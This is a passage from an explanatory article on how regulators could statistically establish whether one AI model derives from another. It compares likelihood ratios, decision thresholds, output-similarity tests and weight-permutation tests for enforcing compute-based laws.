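| 1 to 198 (any pair among the 200 models) | 198 | 3,762 | 19,602 |
| 1 to 8 (same developer, as in the example) | 8 | 152 | 792 |
| 1 to 1 (documents already suggest a link) | 1 | 19 | 99 |

Stemma's ratio of 88 is too low to meet even the civil standard for a pair found by screening everything, but it would be strong evidence if an official already had good reason to suspect the pair. A better result on the same benchmark couldn't change the first row much. Even with perfect detection and no false positives on 672 independent unrelated pairs, the false positive rate could still be as high as 0.45 percent, which would support a ratio of about 225.

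Forensic scientists have dealt with this problem for fingerprints, glass and DNA. In a 2015 guideline, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes tells examiners to consider at least two competing explanations and report how probable the findings are under each. Examiners should leave the probability of the explanations themselves to the court, which also hears the other evidence.

The outcome of a case can depend on which alternative explanation descent is compared with. The likelihood ratio for one of models B and C deriving from the other could be very large when the alternative is that they are completely independent, but close to 1 when the alternative is that both derive from A. Reporting only the first ratio would be accurate but badly misleading, because the developer would almost certainly argue that both models derive from A.

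In the EU, the Commission itself imposes fines on providers of general-purpose models, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them. The Commission would have to persuade the court only if the provider challenged the fine, but it should assume that a provider will challenge a large one.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

An official doesn't need the same certainty to ask a question as to impose a fine. Suppose an action is worth $b$ if the models are related and costs $c$ if they aren't. It is worthwhile when the probability of a link is above

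$$\frac{c}{b+c}.$$

If finding a hidden link does ten times as much good as sending a short request to an honest developer does harm, the official should send the request whenever the probability of a link is above 9 percent. A flag that is right 31 percent of the time easily meets that threshold. If a wrongful fine does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the official should impose a fine only when the probability exceeds 90 percent.

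These are reasonable requirements for four possible steps:

| Step | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Screening | One output test with a threshold fixed in advance and errors measured on comparable models |
| Demand for records | A flag, and a combined total that would cross the legal threshold if the link were real |
| Inspection of weights and training systems | A second test with different weaknesses, or records that are missing or conflict with the first result |
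| Sanction | Weights and records that establish the relevant link, a reliable estimate of the computing power, and a chance for the developer to contest both |

Asking developers for records of the starting checkpoints for the 286 flagged pairs of models is manageable, and an honest developer can answer in a day. But most of the flags are wrong, so publicly naming those developers would be indefensible.

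#### Choosing a second test

Suppose the official runs a second test on the 286 flagged pairs, one that detects 90 percent of related pairs and wrongly flags 1 percent of unrelated ones. If its errors are independent of Stemma's, it flags 79 related pairs and two unrelated ones, so 98 percent of the pairs flagged twice are related. If it repeats half of Stemma's false flags, it flags 99 unrelated pairs, and the share falls to 44 percent.

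Next-token agreement is a poor way to confirm a result from Stemma because training on similar data can produce false positives in both. Running Stemma again with new questions has the same problem. The training-order test and a comparison of weights are better checks because they have different weaknesses.

Output tests may also identify the right family but the wrong member. *TokenPrint* tried to identify the base of each of five models that DeepSeek had made by distilling its R1 model into existing open-weight models. The true base was among the top two candidates for all five models but ranked first for only one. *DistDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tried to identify which of 115 known models had produced a set of answers. Even with the correct model always among the options, matching each set to the model with the closest reference answers was right 81 percent of the time. Training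 a classifier on the reference answers raised that to 90 percent.

#### Comparing the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* offers a further test for when an official can inspect both models. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and their order has no effect on the output. Training starts from random weights, so the fifth unit in one model has no particular connection to the fifth unit in a separately trained model. Further training changes the units but not their order, so the fifth unit of a derived model should still resemble the fifth unit of its source.

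The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the pairing follows the original order. With four units, all four would fall in the original order by chance one time in 24. With thousands of units in each of 32 layers, chance is not a plausible explanation for such a match. The test computes a p-value for each layer from how well the pairing follows the original order, then combines the p-values across layers.

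The 21 models in the comparison mentioned earlier form 69 related pairs and 141 independent ones. For every related pair, the p-value was too small for the software to represent. One of the models, Llemma, started from Llama 2's weights and then trained on 750 billion more tokens, 37.5 percent as many as Llama 2 itself trained on. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, to Llama 2-70B.

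Output similarity did much worse on the same models. Llama 2's next-token probabilities differed more from those of its descendant CodeLlama than from those of two independently trained models, the original Llama and Amber. In the weight tests, sharing training data did not make independent models appear related. The researchers trained two OLMo models on the same dataset from different random weights, and the lowest p-value across four checkpoints and four tests was 0.027, which is not unusual among 16 results.

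A developer can defeat the exact test by shuffling the hidden units, which doesn't change the model's answers. A second version handles this by pairing the two models' units twice, once with each of two sets of weights that must be shuffled together, and checking whether the pairings agree. It has no guaranteed error rate, but its results for the 141 pairs of independent models looked like ordinary p-values. It still detected the link between Llama 2 and a descendant after the researchers replaced any one of 32 layer components with a retrained one.

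These tests count a distilled student as independent if it started from its own random weights, which suits a law that excludes distillation. But if models B and C both started from A, the tests would give a positive result whether or not C went through the training job that produced B. A comparison of weights can therefore settle whether two models share an origin but leave the compliance question open.

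To impose a sanction, an official would still need evidence of the branching point, such as training logs, saved checkpoints or traces of job B's data order, and a reliable figure for the computing power used after it. Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma's scores as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement, and ask investigators to consider them with development records and other technical evidence. If those records show that C branched off too early in job B to cross California's threshold, the developer has no obligations there, even if the family link is certain.
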